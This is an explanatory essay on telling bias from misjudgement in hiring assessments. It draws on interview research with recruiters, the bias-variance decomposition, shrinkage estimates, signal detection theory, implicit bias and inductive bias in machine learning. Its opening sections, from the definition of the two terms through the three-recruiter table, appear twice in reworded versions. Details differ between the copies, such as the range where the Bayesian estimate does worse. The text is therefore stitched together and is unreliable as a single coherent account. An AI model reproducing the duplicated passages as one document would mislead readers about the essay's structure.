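# Bias, prejudice and misjudgement: telling unfair assessments from inaccurate ones

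## What is the difference between bias and misjudgement?

Bias and misjudgement are two ways that people who assess others, such as recruiters, teachers or judges, can go wrong. In everyday speech, a bias is a leaning for or against somebody, usually an unfair one, and a misjudgement is a wrong opinion of somebody. The two often occur together, but they are separate faults. A recruiter can estimate an applicant's ability correctly and still treat her unfairly, or get her ability badly wrong while treating her exactly like everyone else. Hiring is a convenient setting for studying the difference because an applicant has a claim to fair treatment and also has some level of ability, which the employer is trying to estimate.

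In *Finding the Magic Sauce*, Lashkari and Cheng (2023) interviewed a product manager at a company that makes navigation apps. The manager could tell loners from team players by their résumés if they were Canadian or French, but found this "much harder" with Indian résumés. Suppose a manager like this one rejects an engineer from India because her résumé gave no clear picture of her. Someone might call the decision biased, since applicants from familiar countries got a better reading, or mistaken, if she would have done the job well. It may be both. But if she would have done the job badly, the manager made the right decision despite giving her résumé a worse reading than those of her Canadian rivals. And if the manager read every résumé badly that week and passed over equally good Canadians, the manager made many errors but didn't favour any group.

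### A contrast from the dictionary

Before asking people about bias and misjudgement, Mitra Lashkari and Jinghui Cheng, researchers at Polytechnique Montréal, distinguished the two terms, starting from the Oxford English Dictionary. It defines bias as an inclination or prejudice for or against one thing, person or group compared with another, usually in a way that people consider unfair, and misjudgement as the forming of a wrong opinion or conclusion. They observe that both definitions suggest a mistake in estimating someone, but they draw three contrasts. Bias often describes a tendency that exists before the estimate, while misjudgement describes a wrong conclusion after it. Bias involves two or more groups, whereas a recruiter can misjudge a candidate without considering any group. Bias concerns fairness, while misjudgement concerns correctness. In recruiting, then, bias is a recruiter's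 conscious or unconscious prejudice for or against a group of candidates, and misjudgement covers the inaccurate estimates a recruiter can make of a candidate.

Two cases from their introduction illustrate the contrast. In 2015, Amazon found that its machine-learning tool for matching candidates to jobs favoured men, which is a problem of fairness between men and women. Journalists at MIT Technology Review questioned whether automated tools could reliably detect personality traits in recorded interview answers, which is a concern about correctness that would remain even if all the applicants belonged to one group.

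Lashkari interviewed ten recruiters and eight job seekers online, for about an hour each, between May 2021 and May 2022. The recruiters had an average of 5.7 years of hiring experience, and the job seekers all worked in technical jobs. Most of the participants lived in North America. The interviews covered what leads recruiters into bias and misjudgement, what recruiters can do about it (interviewing as a team was one popular answer), the risks of automated tools, and the features people would want in them. The two researchers then coded the transcripts and sorted the codes into themes.

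The paper carefully distinguishes bias from misjudgement but reports most of its results on the two together. Its single list of factors that recruiters named includes personal likings, weak knowledge of the field, the limits of a CV, hurry and cultural difference. A diagram late in the paper marks which themes concern bias and which concern misjudgement, but only under three of its five headings.

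The theme of hurry gives some idea why. One recruiter spent 12 to 20 seconds on each résumé, which leaves little evidence to judge by, so the recruiter has to make up for what is missing. Guessing would spread the errors over all kinds of candidates, while favouring familiar universities would consistently disadvantage people from elsewhere. Hurry is the cause in both cases, and a recruiter looking back on a week's work could hardly tell which had happened. Lashkari and Cheng accept that interviews capture reflection, which may differ from practice, and that their study does not show how often either fault occurs. Telling the faults apart requires comparing estimates with the truth, and that takes a few terms from statistics.

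### Estimates, errors and noise

An estimate is a value that someone assigns to a quantity without knowing it exactly. Here, it is a score out of 100 for how good a candidate is. The error is the estimate minus the true value, so a recruiter who gives 50 to a candidate who merits 60 makes an error of −10. Employers never see the true value, so they use a criterion, a later measure of success such as a supervisor's rating. For now, suppose that the true value is known.

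A set of errors has an average and a spread. Statistical bias is the average error, when that average is not zero. Noise is the scatter of the errors around their average, and variance, the usual measure of it, is the average squared distance from that average. Accuracy is how close the estimates come to the truth. Statisticians often measure the lack of it by the mean squared error: square every error, so that misses in opposite directions cannot cancel, and take the average. The psychologists Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, give the equation that ties these together:

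**mean squared error = (statistical bias)² + variance**

Each error equals *b* + *d*, where *b* is the average error and *d* is the difference between this error and the average. Its square is *b*² + 2*bd* + *d*². When we average over all the candidates, *b*² stays the same because *b* is the same for everyone, 2*bd* becomes zero because the differences above and below an average cancel, and *d*² becomes the variance. The average squared error is therefore *b*² plus the variance.

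In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist called the equation completely trivial and yet extremely important, because it puts noise on the same footing as bias. (He calls the variance "noise squared".) He suspected that noise does more damage than bias in many situations. In one of his examples, an insurance company's executives expected its underwriters to differ by about 10 per cent when pricing the same case, but the actual difference was about 55 per cent.

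Hahn and Harris show that an estimate with some statistical bias can be more accurate than one with none, and their example can be adapted to hiring. A recruiter watches a candidate complete four out of five short tasks and wants to know what share of such tasks she would complete in the long run. The obvious estimate is four fifths, or 80 per cent, and this method has no statistical bias. A Bayesian, who starts from a prior assumption and revises it in the light of evidence, might begin by treating every share from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives five sevenths, or about 71 per cent. The Bayesian method is biased because it pulls estimates towards 50 per cent, but it is less affected by luck in the five attempts. Averaged over all possible true shares, its mean squared error is 1/42,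 more than a quarter lower than the obvious method's 1/30. It does worse only for candidates whose true share is close to 0 or 100 per cent.

Fairness concerns whether people get the treatment they are owed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* entry takes its core definition from the Institutes of Justinian, a sixth-century codification of Roman law, in which justice is the will "to render to each his due". The entry also links justice with applying rules impartially and consistently, so that relevantly similar cases get the same treatment. Errors can be evidence of unfairness, but concluding from them that an assessment is unfair requires some view of what candidates are owed.

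### Three recruiters

Suppose two candidates from group A and two from group B all deserve a score of 60. Three recruiters score them. The first is harsh and takes ten points off everyone. The second is erratic and, within each group, scores one candidate ten points too high and the other ten too low. The third is partial, adding ten points for members of A and taking ten off for members of B.

| Recruiter | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | Average error | Variance | Mean squared error | Average error in A | Average error in B |
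|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | −10 | 0 | 100 | −10 | −10 |
| Erratic | 70 | 50 | 70 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial | 70 | 70 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 | +10 | −10 |

Every score is off by ten points, so the mean squared error is 100 in each row. The equation sets the harsh recruiter apart, whose 100 is all statistical bias and no noise, but it doesn't separate the erratic recruiter from the partial one. Both give two 70s and two 50s, and they differ only in who receives them. An employer who checked overall accuracy, the average error and the spread would have no reason to prefer either. The difference appears only when the employer sorts the errors by group. The partial recruiter's errors look like noise across the whole pool, but within each group they are pure statistical bias, ten points too high for A and ten points too low for B.

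Four candidates are too few to support that conclusion in real life. If the erratic recruiter assigned two errors of +10 and two of −10 at random, they would split along group lines one time in three. Hahn and Harris hold that statistical bias is a property of an average, and that a researcher who alleges it has to show that it holds over a broad range of cases and has harmful consequences. So each row is best read as a habit that the recruiter repeats over hundreds of candidates.

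Kahneman told Nesterak that people can recognise bias in a single decision, as when an employer turns a woman down because she is a woman, while noise can be seen only in statistics. I think he differs from Hahn and Harris mostly because he is discussing a different subject.

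## What is the difference between bias and misjudgement?

Bias and misjudgement are two ways that people who assess others, such as recruiters, teachers or judges, can go wrong. In everyday speech, a bias is a leaning for or against somebody, usually an unfair one, and a misjudgement is a wrong opinion of somebody. The two often occur together, but they are separate faults. A recruiter can estimate an applicant's ability correctly and still treat her unfairly, or treat her like everyone else and still get her ability badly wrong. Hiring is a convenient setting for studying the difference because applicants have a claim to fair treatment and employers are trying to estimate their ability.

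Lashkari and Cheng (2023), in *Finding the Magic Sauce*, interviewed a product manager at a navigation app company who could pick out the loners and the team players from Canadian or French résumés, but found this "much harder" with an Indian résumé. Suppose a manager like this one rejects an engineer from India because her résumé gave no clear picture of her. The decision could be called biased, because the manager read applicants from familiar countries better, and also mistaken, if she would have done the job well. If she would have done it badly, the manager reached the right answer but gave her a less fair hearing than her Canadian rivals. If the manager read every résumé badly that week and passed over equally good Canadians, the decision was mistaken but not biased.

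### A contrast from the dictionary

Mitra Lashkari and Jinghui Cheng, researchers at Polytechnique Montréal, had to distinguish the two words before asking people about them, and they started with the Oxford English Dictionary. It defines bias as an inclination or prejudice for or against one thing, person or group compared with another, usually in a way that people consider unfair, and misjudgement as the forming of a wrong opinion or conclusion. Lashkari and Cheng observe that both definitions suggest a mistake in estimating someone, but they draw three contrasts. Bias often describes a tendency that exists before the estimate, while misjudgement often describes a wrong conclusion after it. Bias involves two or more groups, whereas a recruiter can misjudge a candidate without considering any group. Bias concerns fairness, while misjudgement concerns correctness. In recruiting, then, bias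 is a recruiter's prejudice, conscious or not, for or against a group of candidates, and misjudgement covers the inaccurate estimates a recruiter can make of a candidate.

Two cases from their introduction illustrate the contrast. Amazon found in 2015 that its machine-learning tool for matching candidates to jobs favoured men, which is a problem of fairness between two groups. Journalists at MIT Technology Review questioned whether automated tools could reliably detect personality traits in recorded interview answers. Their concern was accuracy, and it would apply even if all the applicants belonged to one group.

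Lashkari interviewed ten recruiters and eight job seekers online, for about an hour each, between May 2021 and May 2022. The recruiters had an average of 5.7 years of hiring experience. Most participants came from North America, and all the job seekers worked in the technology industry. The interviews covered what leads recruiters into bias and misjudgement, what recruiters can do about it (interviewing as a team was one popular answer), the risks of automated tools and the features people would want in them. The two researchers then coded the transcripts and sorted the codes into themes.

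They separate the words carefully but report most of the results together. Personal likings, weak knowledge of the field, the limits of a CV, hurry and cultural difference appear in a single list of factors that recruiters named. A diagram late in the paper marks which themes concern bias and which concern misjudgement, but only under three of its five headings.

Hurry may be part of the reason. One recruiter spent 12 to 20 seconds on each résumé. That gives little evidence, so the recruiter has to fill the gap somehow. Guesswork would spread the errors over all kinds of candidates, while a fondness for familiar universities would push the errors in one direction, against people from elsewhere. Hurry is the cause in both cases, and a recruiter looking back on a week's work could hardly tell which had happened. Lashkari and Cheng accept that interviews capture recruiters' reflections, which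 may differ from their practice, and that their study does not show how often either fault occurs. Telling the faults apart requires comparing estimates with the truth, and that takes a few terms from statistics.

### Estimates, errors and noise

An estimate is a value that someone assigns to a quantity without knowing it exactly. In this section, it is a score out of 100 for how good a candidate is. The error is the estimate minus the true value, so a recruiter who gives 50 to a candidate who merits 60 makes an error of −10. Employers never see the true value, so they use a criterion, which is a later measure of success such as a supervisor's rating. We will assume for now that the true value is known.

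A set of errors has an average and a spread. Statistical bias is the average error, when that average is not zero. Noise is the scatter of the errors around their average, and variance, the usual measure of it, is the average squared distance from that average. Accuracy is how close the estimates come to the truth. Statisticians often measure the lack of it by the mean squared error: square every error, so that misses in opposite directions cannot cancel, and take the average. The psychologists Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, give the equation that ties these together:

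mean squared error = (statistical bias)² + variance

To prove this, we can write each error as *b* + *d*, where *b* is the average error and *d* is this error's difference from the average. The squared error is then *b*² + 2*bd* + *d*². When we average over all the candidates, *b*² stays the same because *b* is the same for everyone, and *d*² becomes the variance. The 2*bd* term averages to zero because the differences above and below the average cancel.

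In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, the psychologist told Nesterak that the equation is completely trivial and yet extremely important, because it puts noise on the same footing as bias. He suspected that in many situations noise does more damage than bias. His book *Noise* gives the example of an insurance company whose executives expected underwriters pricing the same case to differ by about 10 per cent, when the actual figure was nearer 55 per cent.

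Statistical bias is not in itself a fault. Hahn and Harris show that a biased estimate can be more accurate than an unbiased one, and their example carries over to hiring. A recruiter watches a candidate complete four of five short tasks and wants to know what share of such tasks she would complete in the long run. The obvious answer is 80 per cent, and this method has no statistical bias. A Bayesian, who starts from a prior assumption and revises it as evidence comes in, might begin by treating every share from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives five sevenths, or about 71 per cent. The Bayesian method is biased because it pulls estimates towards 50 per cent, but it also reacts less to luck in the five attempts. Averaged over all possible true shares, its mean squared error is 1/42, more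 than a quarter lower than the obvious method's 1/30. It does worse only for candidates whose true share is above roughly 87 per cent or below 13.

Fairness, by contrast, concerns whether people get the treatment they are owed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* entry takes its core definition from the Institutes of Justinian, a sixth-century codification of Roman law, in which justice is the will "to render to each his due". The entry also links justice with applying rules impartially and consistently, so that relevantly similar cases get the same treatment. Errors can be evidence of unfairness, but inferring unfairness from them requires some view of what candidates are owed.

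### Three recruiters

Suppose two candidates from group A and two from group B all merit a score of 60. Three recruiters score them. The first is harsh and takes ten points off everybody. The second is erratic and, within each group, scores one candidate ten points too high and the other ten too low. The third is partial, adding ten points for members of A and taking ten off for members of B.

| Recruiter | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | Average error | Variance | Mean squared error | Average error in A | Average error in B |
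|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | −10 | 0 | 100 | −10 | −10 |
| Erratic | 70 | 50 | 70 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial | 70 | 70 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 | +10 | −10 |

Every score misses by ten points, so the mean squared error is 100 in each row. The equation sets the harsh recruiter apart, whose 100 is all statistical bias and no noise, but it doesn't separate the erratic recruiter from the partial one. Both give two 70s and two 50s, and differ only in who receives them. An employer who checked overall accuracy, the average error and the spread would find the two identical. The difference appears only when the employer sorts the errors by group. The partial recruiter's errors look like noise across the whole pool, but within each group they are entirely statistical bias, with A scored ten points too high and B ten points too low.

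In real life, four candidates would be too few to support that conclusion. If the erratic recruiter assigned two errors of +10 and two of −10 at random, they would split along group lines one time in three. Hahn and Harris stress that bias in the statistical sense is a property of an average, and that a researcher who claims a bias is harmful has to show that it holds over a broad range of cases and reduces accuracy. Each row of the table therefore represents a habit that the recruiter repeats over hundreds of candidates.

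Kahneman, however, told Nesterak that people can recognise bias in a single decision, as when an employer turns a woman down because she is a woman, while noise shows up only in statistics. His example concerns the employer's reason, which can affect a single decision, while Hahn and Harris are talking about an average error, which takes many decisions to establish. Kahneman makes this distinction himself on a page about his ideas by the bank UBS, where he warns that a mental mechanism that produces errors is not the same as an average error.

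### Before and after, groups, fairness

The three recruiters can be used to check Lashkari and Cheng's contrasts one at a time. One contrast is that bias comes before the estimate and misjudgement after it. This describes how prejudice usually works, but it is a poor test for it. It fits the partial recruiter if a dislike of group B came before the low scores, but the scores alone cannot show that. They would be the same if the recruiter liked both groups equally and asked an interview question that only members of A had any reason to understand. The product manager who struggled with Indian résumés may be a similar case, since the trouble arose in the reading and the manager expressed no hostility. The harsh recruiter's severity, by contrast, exists before any candidate arrives, yet it is not a prejudice against anyone in particular. An old misjudgement can also lead to a new leaning. Some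 recruiters in the study found it difficult to change their attitude to certain candidates after one had lied to them.

Favouritism is a counterexample to the claim that bias needs two or more groups. A recruiter might give A1 a score of 70 because she is a friend's daughter, and give the other three their correct 60. Most people would call that biased, though the favoured "group" has one member. The Oxford definition allows for this because it mentions a person as well as a group; Lashkari and Cheng narrowed it to groups. Yet one of their recruiters described a hiring manager who resisted a strong candidate by saying "I don't really like this person personally", and they list this among the sources of bias.

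Comparing average errors by group can be misleading in such cases. The friend's daughter raises the average error in A to +5, which looks like a mild preference for A, even though the recruiter doesn't favour the group. If the recruiter also takes ten points off A2 because of a grudge, the average error is zero in both groups, and the assessments look unbiased.

Bias does seem to need a comparison. *Discrimination is a Comparative Injustice*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, argues this for racial discrimination. Its example is a university that rejects a white applicant while admitting a minority applicant with the same qualifications. The article argues that without the disadvantage relative to the other applicant, there would be no complaint. The friend's daughter fits the pattern, since the other three can object only that she got more than they did for the same merit. Misjudgement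 needs no comparison, and Lashkari and Cheng are right on this point. A recruiter who gives 50 to a candidate worth 60 has misjudged her even if nobody else applied.

The contrast between fairness and correctness is the most useful of the three, but ordinary usage doesn't always follow it. Fairness comes into misjudgement in the *Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary*, where to misjudge a person is to form a wrong opinion of them, especially one that leads to unfair dealings with them. The same dictionary's entry for *bias* covers inaccuracy in research results, which is a matter of correctness, and a harmless special interest, as in a course with a practical bias, which need not be unfair. The *Oxford English Dictionary* also has a statistical sense, quoted on Grand Valley State University Libraries' *Bias* page, of a "systematic distortion of an expected statistical result". Lashkari and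 Cheng switch senses too. When they discuss cognitive bias, they borrow a definition by Haselton and colleagues that uses a standard of correctness, on which human thinking yields pictures of the world that are "systematically distorted compared to some aspect of objective reality". This doesn't refute their contrast, since they acknowledge conflicting definitions and choose the most common one, but a reader can tell little from the word "bias" alone about which complaint a writer has in mind.

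Inaccuracy can also treat people unfairly. The erratic recruiter favours neither group, but gives A1 a score of 70 and A2 a score of 50 when they merit the same score. If justice requires treating like cases alike, A2 has a grievance, and so does B2. Kahneman took this view of noise. On the UBS page he describes an experiment in which 208 American federal judges passed sentence on the same cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by four years on average, which he calls an intolerable lottery. He also holds that it "violates fairness" when an insurance customer's premium depends on which underwriter handles the file.

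A lottery can be fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a coin toss is a fair way to decide who starts a game, because neither side has a claim to go first. Drawing lots for one job among four equally good candidates might be fair for the same reason. But the erratic recruiter's errors also affect choices between candidates who are not equally good. A candidate who merits 65 and gets an error of −10 will lose to one who merits 50 and gets an error of +10.

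It is harder to say whether the harsh recruiter is unfair. Everyone gets the same score for the same merit, so no candidate can complain that others were treated better. The philosopher John Broome would call this fair. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes his view that fairness is "only a relative matter", so that candidates with equal claims get perfect fairness as long as they all receive the same amount, however small. Suppose the employer hires everyone who scores above 55, and all four candidates deserve a job but none gets one. On Broome's account, this outcome may well be wrong, but it is not unfair. Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, finds problems with restricting fairness in this way, and with holding that fairness does not itself require anyone to satisfy the candidates' claims. Anyone who shares those doubts can hold that the four candidates were treated unfairly.

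Even on Broome's account, the harsh recruiter avoids unfairness only while working alone. If the employer splits the applications between the harsh recruiter and a generous colleague who adds ten points to everybody, equally good candidates get 50 or 70 depending on who assesses them. Each recruiter is consistent, but the firm's errors now average zero with a variance of 100, and the harsh recruiter's candidates are in the same position as A2 was with the erratic one.

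Treatment can also be unfair when the scores are accurate. A manager might accept four correct scores of 60 and then give the job to someone from group A out of dislike for group B. A prejudiced guess that happens to be right would belong in the same cell of the table below. The harsh recruiter's place in the table depends on whether one agrees with Broome.

| | Accurate estimates | Inaccurate estimates |
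|---|---|---|
| **Fair** | A recruiter scores all four candidates 60, and the employer treats them alike. | The harsh recruiter scores all four 50 (fair on Broome's view, open to dispute on others). |
| **Unfair** | A manager accepts four correct scores of 60 and passes over group B out of dislike. | The partial recruiter scores A candidates 70 and B candidates 50. The erratic recruiter scores equally good candidates 70 and 50, whatever their group. |

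## How many different things does "bias" mean?

Many researchers who study bias never define it. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on how AI systems treat people of different genders, races and other identities, and found that 155 of them (82 per cent) gave no working definition of bias. Of these, 61 gave examples of biased behaviour instead, and the other 94 relied on a mathematical measure, such as the difference between the numbers of men and women in a set of retrieved images.

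"Bias" has at least eight established meanings. They differ in what standard a biased person or estimate departs from, whether they involve groups, and whether calling something biased is a criticism.

### Partiality in everyday speech

Ghosh and Wilson trace the word to the Old French *biais*, meaning a slant. They say it came into English through the game of bowls, where the balls curved because they were weighted on one side. In everyday speech, a biased assessor is one who isn't impartial, meaning that they consider something other than each candidate's merits. This kind of bias may involve groups but doesn't have to, as when a recruiter favours a friend's daughter.

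In everyday use, "bias" is usually a criticism, though sometimes a mild one. *Defining bias in AI-systems* (Lindloff and Siegert, 2025) gives the example of someone who answers a loved one's praise of a new haircut with "well, you're a bit biased". A manager uses the word in a similar way when she tells a hiring panel that she is biased because she used to teach the candidate. She says so to let the panel give her praise less weight, though the praise may still be correct.

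Hahn and Harris point out that the dictionary definitions apply to both beliefs and decisions. One manager might mistakenly believe that graduates of his old university make better engineers, while another might know that they don't and hire them anyway. People would call both managers biased, but only the first has misjudged anybody.

### Average error, and a case where it helps

Statistical bias is measured against the true value. It involves groups only if somebody sorts the errors by group, and statisticians don't use the term as a criticism. Some bias can improve accuracy, as with the estimate from five short tasks, and an employer can use the same effect on interview scores.

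Suppose that the merit of a firm's applicants averages 60 with a variance of 100, so a typical applicant is about ten points from the average. An interviewer's score equals the applicant's merit plus a random error, which averages zero and also has a variance of 100. These raw scores have no statistical bias, and their mean squared error is 100. The firm then moves every score halfway towards 60, so that 80 becomes 70 and 50 becomes 55. This makes the scores biased, because strong applicants now score too low on average and weak ones too high. But it also halves every random error, which cuts the variance of the errors to 25.

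| Candidate's merit | Average shrunken score | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error, shrunken | Mean squared error, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| 70 | 65 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| 80 | 70 | 100 | 25 | 125 | 100 |
| 90 | 75 | 225 | 25 | 250 | 100 |

Over the whole pool, the squared bias averages 25 and the variance is 25, so shrinking halves the mean squared error from 100 to 50. It increases the error only for candidates whose merit is more than about 17 points from the average, roughly one in twelve if merit follows a bell curve.

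However, the employer sees only scores, not merit. If merit and errors both follow bell curves, the applicants who score 80 in the interview have an average merit of 70, because many of them were lucky on the day. The raw score is correct on average for people of any given merit, but ten points too high on average for people who scored 80. The shrunken score is correct on average for people who receive any given score, so those with a shrunken 70 have an average merit of 70, but it is generally wrong on average for people of a given merit. Whether an estimate looks biased therefore depends on whether candidates are grouped by merit or by score.

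If every applicant has one interview, shrinking the scores leaves their order unchanged. It can change the order when the firm knows more about some applicants than about others. Suppose one candidate scores 80 in a single interview and another averages 76 over four. The best weight for a score is the variance of merit divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. For the single interview, the weight is 100/200, or 0.5, and the estimate is 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 70. Averaging four interviews cuts the error variance to 25, so the weight is 100/125, or 0.8, and the estimate is 60 + 0.8 × 16 = 72.8. The second candidate now ranks higher and is the better bet for the employer, but the first might fairly complain that she lost because the firm interviewed her only once.

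### Departures from rational thinking

The best-known use of "bias" in psychology comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In the 1970s they began to collect cases in which people's judgements depart from probability theory and from rational choice theory, which recommends the option with the highest expected benefit. Hahn and Harris describe a bias in this sense as a systematic departure from those standards. Tversky and Kahneman attributed these departures to heuristics, rules of thumb that often work but sometimes fail in predictable ways.

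One example is neglect of the base rate, which here is the share of applicants who can do the job. Suppose 10 of every 100 applicants can do it, and a test passes nine of those 10 but also nine of the 90 who can't. Eighteen people pass, and only half of them can do the job. A recruiter who concludes from this "90 per cent reliable" test that anyone who passes is 90 per cent likely to be able to do the job has ignored how few of the applicants could.

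The same habit can look like the opposite fault. If 90 of every 100 applicants are suitable, 81 of them pass, as does one of the ten unsuitable applicants, so someone who passes is almost 99 per cent likely to be suitable. A recruiter who still says 90 per cent is now too cautious. Hahn and Harris ask for evidence from a broad range of cases partly because of reversals like this. They also complain that experiments in the Tversky and Kahneman tradition seldom measure how much departing from the correct answer harms people.

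In research on heuristics and biases, calling someone biased criticises their reasoning rather than their fairness. Gigerenzer and Brighton say in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009) that researchers in this tradition often described heuristics as sometimes good and sometimes bad, yet designed virtually every experiment to show people violating some standard of rationality.

Social psychologists have often used "bias" without stating any standard. In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave people two invented studies, one suggesting that capital punishment deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't. The participants found the study that supported their own view more convincing, and their opinions moved further apart. Two interviewers who read the same mixed references might each become surer of their first impression in the same way. Hahn and Harris observe that this use of "bias" is close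 to the everyday idea of partiality, and that researchers usually assume, without showing, that such partiality makes beliefs less accurate on average.

### Gigerenzer's objection

Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, accepts that a bias is a systematic discrepancy between people's judgements and a true value or norm. But he argues in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018) that researchers often choose the wrong norm. His "bias bias" is the tendency to see systematic bias where there is only random error, or no error at all.

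His main example concerns coin tosses. Most people think that a fair coin is more likely to produce two heads and then a tail (HHT) than three heads (HHH). Psychologists have called this a fallacy because each string has a probability of one in eight, which is correct for three tosses. But in four tosses, HHT appears somewhere in four of the 16 equally likely sequences and HHH in only three. Both strings occur four times in total, but two of the HHH occurrences are in the same sequence, HHHH. If an employer put the four-toss question in an aptitude test and scored "equally likely" as the right answer, candidates who correctly chose HHT would lose marks.

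Gigerenzer concedes that the intuition is wrong when the sequence of tosses is no longer than the string, so the dispute is about which question people think they are answering. He believes their intuitions fit ordinary experience, in which people see many tosses but never infinitely many.

He makes a similar complaint about a study in which 39 students estimated how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. They seemed to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. Hertwig and colleagues repeated the study and found the same pattern when they predicted the estimates from the true figures, but the reverse when they predicted the true figures from the estimates. Gigerenzer attributes both patterns to random error. The apparent bias in the interview scores above similarly depends on how the checker sorts the data.

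Base-rate neglect can still cause harm, but Gigerenzer disputes that it is hard to correct. When 160 gynaecologists received information about mammograms as probabilities, only 21 per cent could work out the chance that a woman with a positive result had cancer. After they learned to restate the problem as counts of people, as in the example of the 18 applicants who pass, 87 per cent could.

### Response bias

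Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one of the two answers. Only the second is called bias. In hiring, a hit is a suitable candidate whom the recruiter accepts, and a false alarm is an unsuitable one whom the recruiter accepts. The usual model assumes that the recruiter's impressions of suitable and unsuitable candidates follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the recruiter accepts everyone above some cutoff. If *H* is the hit rate, *F* is the false-alarm rate, and *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, then:

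sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Sensitivity is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. The criterion is how far the cutoff is from the midpoint between the peaks, so zero is neutral and a positive value is strict.

Suppose one recruiter accepts 84 per cent of suitable candidates and 16 per cent of unsuitable ones. The *z* values are 0.99 and −0.99, so *d′* is about 2 and *c* is 0. A colleague accepts 69 per cent of suitable candidates and 7 per cent of unsuitable ones. The *z* values are 0.50 and −1.48, so *d′* is again about 2, but *c* is about 0.5. The two are equally good at telling suitable candidates from unsuitable ones, but the colleague is biased towards rejecting candidates.

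Hahn and Harris stress that such a bias can be rational. The best cutoff depends on how common suitable candidates are and on what each outcome is worth. The recruiter should accept a candidate when the impression she makes is more likely to come from a suitable person than from an unsuitable one by at least this factor:

(share unsuitable ÷ share suitable) × (benefit of a right rejection + cost of a wrong acceptance) ÷ (benefit of a right acceptance + cost of a wrong rejection)

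(Hahn and Harris print the first fraction upside down, which conflicts with their remark that a neutral cutoff produces many false alarms when a disease is rare.) If 100 of 1,000 applicants are suitable and all the stakes are equal, the factor is 9. With a *d′* of 2, the best criterion is then about 1.1.

| Criterion | Suitable people accepted, out of 100 | Unsuitable people accepted, out of 900 | Right decisions, out of 1,000 |
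|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (neutral) | 84 | 144 | 840 |
| 0.5 | 69 | 63 | 906 |
| 1.1 (most accurate) | 46 | 16 | 930 |

The most accurate recruiter turns away more than half of the suitable people. If turning away a suitable person costs the firm nine times as much as accepting an unsuitable one, and right decisions bring no separate benefit, the factor falls to 1 and the neutral recruiter does best.

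Response bias can involve groups, but it need not. A recruiter who uses a criterion of 0 for men and 0.5 for women accepts 84 per cent of suitable men and 69 per cent of suitable women, although the recruiter's sensitivity is the same for both. The manager who struggled to read Indian résumés instead had low sensitivity for one group. To correct these faults, an employer would need to lower the cutoff for women in the first case and give the manager better evidence in the second.

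### Implicit bias

People can also prefer one thing over another without knowing it. Greenwald and Banaji helped establish the study of such implicit attitudes in 1995. In *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022), Traag and Waltman explain why only some of these attitudes count as biases. A person who claims to like apples and pears equally but tends to pick apples has an implicit preference. Nobody calls it a bias, because nobody thinks apples and pears deserve equal treatment. A researcher who claims to have no preference between articles by men and by women but tends to read those by men has an implicit bias. Calling an implicit preference a bias therefore implies that it is unfair because it departs from a moral ideal, in this case the equal treatment of men and women.

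Suppose a recruiter who sincerely denies any preference for men chooses between a man and a woman with matching qualifications 100 times, and picks the man 70 times. Chance is a poor explanation, since a fair coin would come up heads 70 times or more in only about one of every 25,000 sets of 100 tosses. But the count alone can't show that the preference is unconscious, because it would look the same if the recruiter were lying. The choices don't show any misjudgement either, since the recruiter may rate every pair as equal and break the ties in the men's favour.

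### Bias as a design choice in machine learning

Engineers who build learning systems often introduce bias on purpose. This inductive bias is a preference for some explanations of the data over others. Suppose a hiring program records three yes-or-no facts about each applicant: whether she has a degree, has experience, and passed a work sample. This gives eight possible profiles, and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for sorting them into good and bad hires. The firm has hired people with five of the profiles and knows how they turned out. Eight rules fit those results perfectly, but for each of the other three profiles, four of these rules predict success and four predict failure. If the program treats all the rules as equally good, it has no basis for predicting how a new kind of applicant will do. It needs some preference, such as one for rules that use a single fact.

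*Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues, 2026) quotes Dietterich and Kong's 1995 point that without bias a system has no foundation for "generalization or prediction". An inductive bias is a departure from complete openness to every possible rule, a standard that no designer would want to meet.

But too strong a preference can make predictions worse. Hahn and Harris describe an experiment by Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, who trained neural networks of different sizes on 200 images of handwritten digits and tested them on 600 others. The small networks had high statistical bias because they could represent few rules, while the large ones had high variance because they fitted the quirks of their training images. The preference can also harm a particular group. If the work sample predicts success for one group of applicants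 and experience predicts it for another, a program that can use only one of these facts will predict poorly for one of the groups.

In neural networks, "bias" also means a constant that each artificial neuron adds to the weighted sum of its inputs. Lindloff and Siegert trace this use to ADALINE, a network that Bernard Widrow developed in 1960. A simple screening program might invite applicants for whom 2 × test score + years of experience − 20 is above zero. Here −20 is the bias, and changing it to −15 would make the program invite more people of every kind. Much like the criterion in signal detection, the bias moves the cutoff without changing the evidence.

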